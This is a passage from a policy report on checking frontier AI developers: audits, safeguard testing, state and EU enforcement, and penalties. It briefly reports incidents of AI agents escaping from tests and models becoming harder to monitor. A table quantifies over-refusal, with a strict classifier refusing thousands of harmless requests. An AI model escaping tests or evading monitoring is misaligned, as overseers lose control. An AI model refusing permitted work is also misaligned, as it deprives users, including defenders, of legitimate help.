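An official can easily confirm that a company published a safety framework, but not that the company followed it. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal for federal law, a developer would write its own framework, report on it, and decide what to redact. The annual audit would check whether the developer followed that framework, but not whether the report was complete. She suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which would make it much harder to hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

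Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a company can only report what it has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but the European Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Anthropic found its three summer incidents only by searching old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Developers of open-weight models are in a worse position because they can't observe what downloaded copies do.

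An auditor can look for what the company missed or left out, if the company gives enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so even a good audit can't currently rule out such deception.

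### Whether the measure works

Testing a safeguard means measuring how many dangerous requests get through and how many harmless ones the model refuses. A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. The following comparison of two hypothetical settings assumes that ten of every million requests are dangerous.

| Setting | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests missed, per million | Harmless requests refused, per million |
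|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.05% | 1 | 500 |
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The strict setting refuses over 10,000 additional harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. That may be worth it for engineered viruses, but it is hard to justify for ordinary malware, where many of the refused users would be defenders. If a law only requires "effective" safeguards, a tester can measure both settings accurately and still not know which passes. If the law counts only missed harms, developers have a reason to refuse too much. A useful standard would therefore limit each kind of error, with different limits for different hazards.

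Most of the cost of testing a safeguard is specialists' time. If 300 independent attacks all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed. Suppose each attack takes a specialist an hour to write and assess, so that one test of one hazard takes 300 hours. If the developer updates its model or classifier every two weeks, testing every version takes 7,800 hours a year, the work of about four full-time specialists. A frontier developer can easily afford four salaries, but few people have the skills, and every developer would need such specialists for every hazard.

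*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so skipping the retests is risky. It recommends automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly, with deeper reviews at intervals and after a major release or serious incident. Software could rerun old attacks after every update, and specialists could concentrate on inventing new ones. The testers would have to keep some attacks secret, because a developer could train its classifier to block only the attacks it knows about.

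Nobody can run a comparable test of a general reporting duty, because an inspector can confirm that a company reported a training run on time but can't confirm that the report made a catastrophe less likely.

### Who does the checking

Illinois's S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Mondaq, an independent auditor must examine each large developer's risks and safeguards every year from January 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the full report to the state's emergency agency or attorney general on request.

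The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, so auditors would face the same pressure as verifiers under the FRONTIER Act to be lenient. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but mostly not for AI. Khan doubts there is a real pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI, and Illinois has left about a year for one to form.

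Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to trace, though it wouldn't show that an auditor was competent.

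*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accounting firms that audit American listed companies. Such a body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a lenient auditor would risk losing all its clients instead of one.

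Governments that want to do their own testing face the same shortage. A draft House bill from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Khan thinks the main limit at that level of funding would be expert staff, since running tests costs much less than training a model. Special hiring powers can speed up recruitment but can't raise salaries to industry levels. Many suitable candidates have worked at the laboratories they would inspect, so the centre would also need rules to keep them off cases involving former employers.

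The EU has made some progress. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission is also building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely only on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But the work will grow quickly, with Mondaq citing projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

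### The European enforcement record

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the office's powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines. In extreme cases, the office can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information.

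The office sent its first requests in late August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered both safety and copyright, but the safety campaign was probably smaller than that suggests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the 30-plus companies were those that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. A separate set of requests asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the Commission hasn't said how many developers received it. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

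On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies. A Commission official disagreed, saying that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The official's reading would close a serious gap, because the worst known incidents all began in tests, but a court may not accept it.

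A formal case could settle the question. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from 4 December, cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. The sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies. It had not announced a fine or a finding that either company broke the law.

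Draft procedural rules may also give the Commission more time to build a case. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The extra time would help a regulator short of specialists, but a decision ten years after an incident would come too late to change how the developer built the model.

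### American penalties and the White House Accord

The possible penalties differ far more than the duties do.

| Rule | Outside check | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside experts must test the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California's S.B. 53 | None required | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
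| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | The state attorney general | Civil penalties |
| White House Accord | Outside auditor, by promise | Nobody with legal power to enforce it | None |

For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about $60 million and California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of revenue. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public lawsuit could drive away customers. But $1 million is less than many developers would save by releasing a model a week earlier, so California relies mainly on publicity and companies' wish to stay on good terms with the state.

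Virkkunen said in November that several American states were also investigating the incidents, but didn't name the states or mention any penalties. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general, so it doesn't need a law on frontier AI to pursue a company that misdescribes its safeguards, though it would have more trouble pursuing one that described weak safeguards honestly.

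The day before that confirmation, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These are sensible measures that companies can adopt straight away, whereas Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could hire a weak auditor, ignore a strong one or leave the accord without paying a fine. But if it broke its promises while still telling customers that it was complying, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception.
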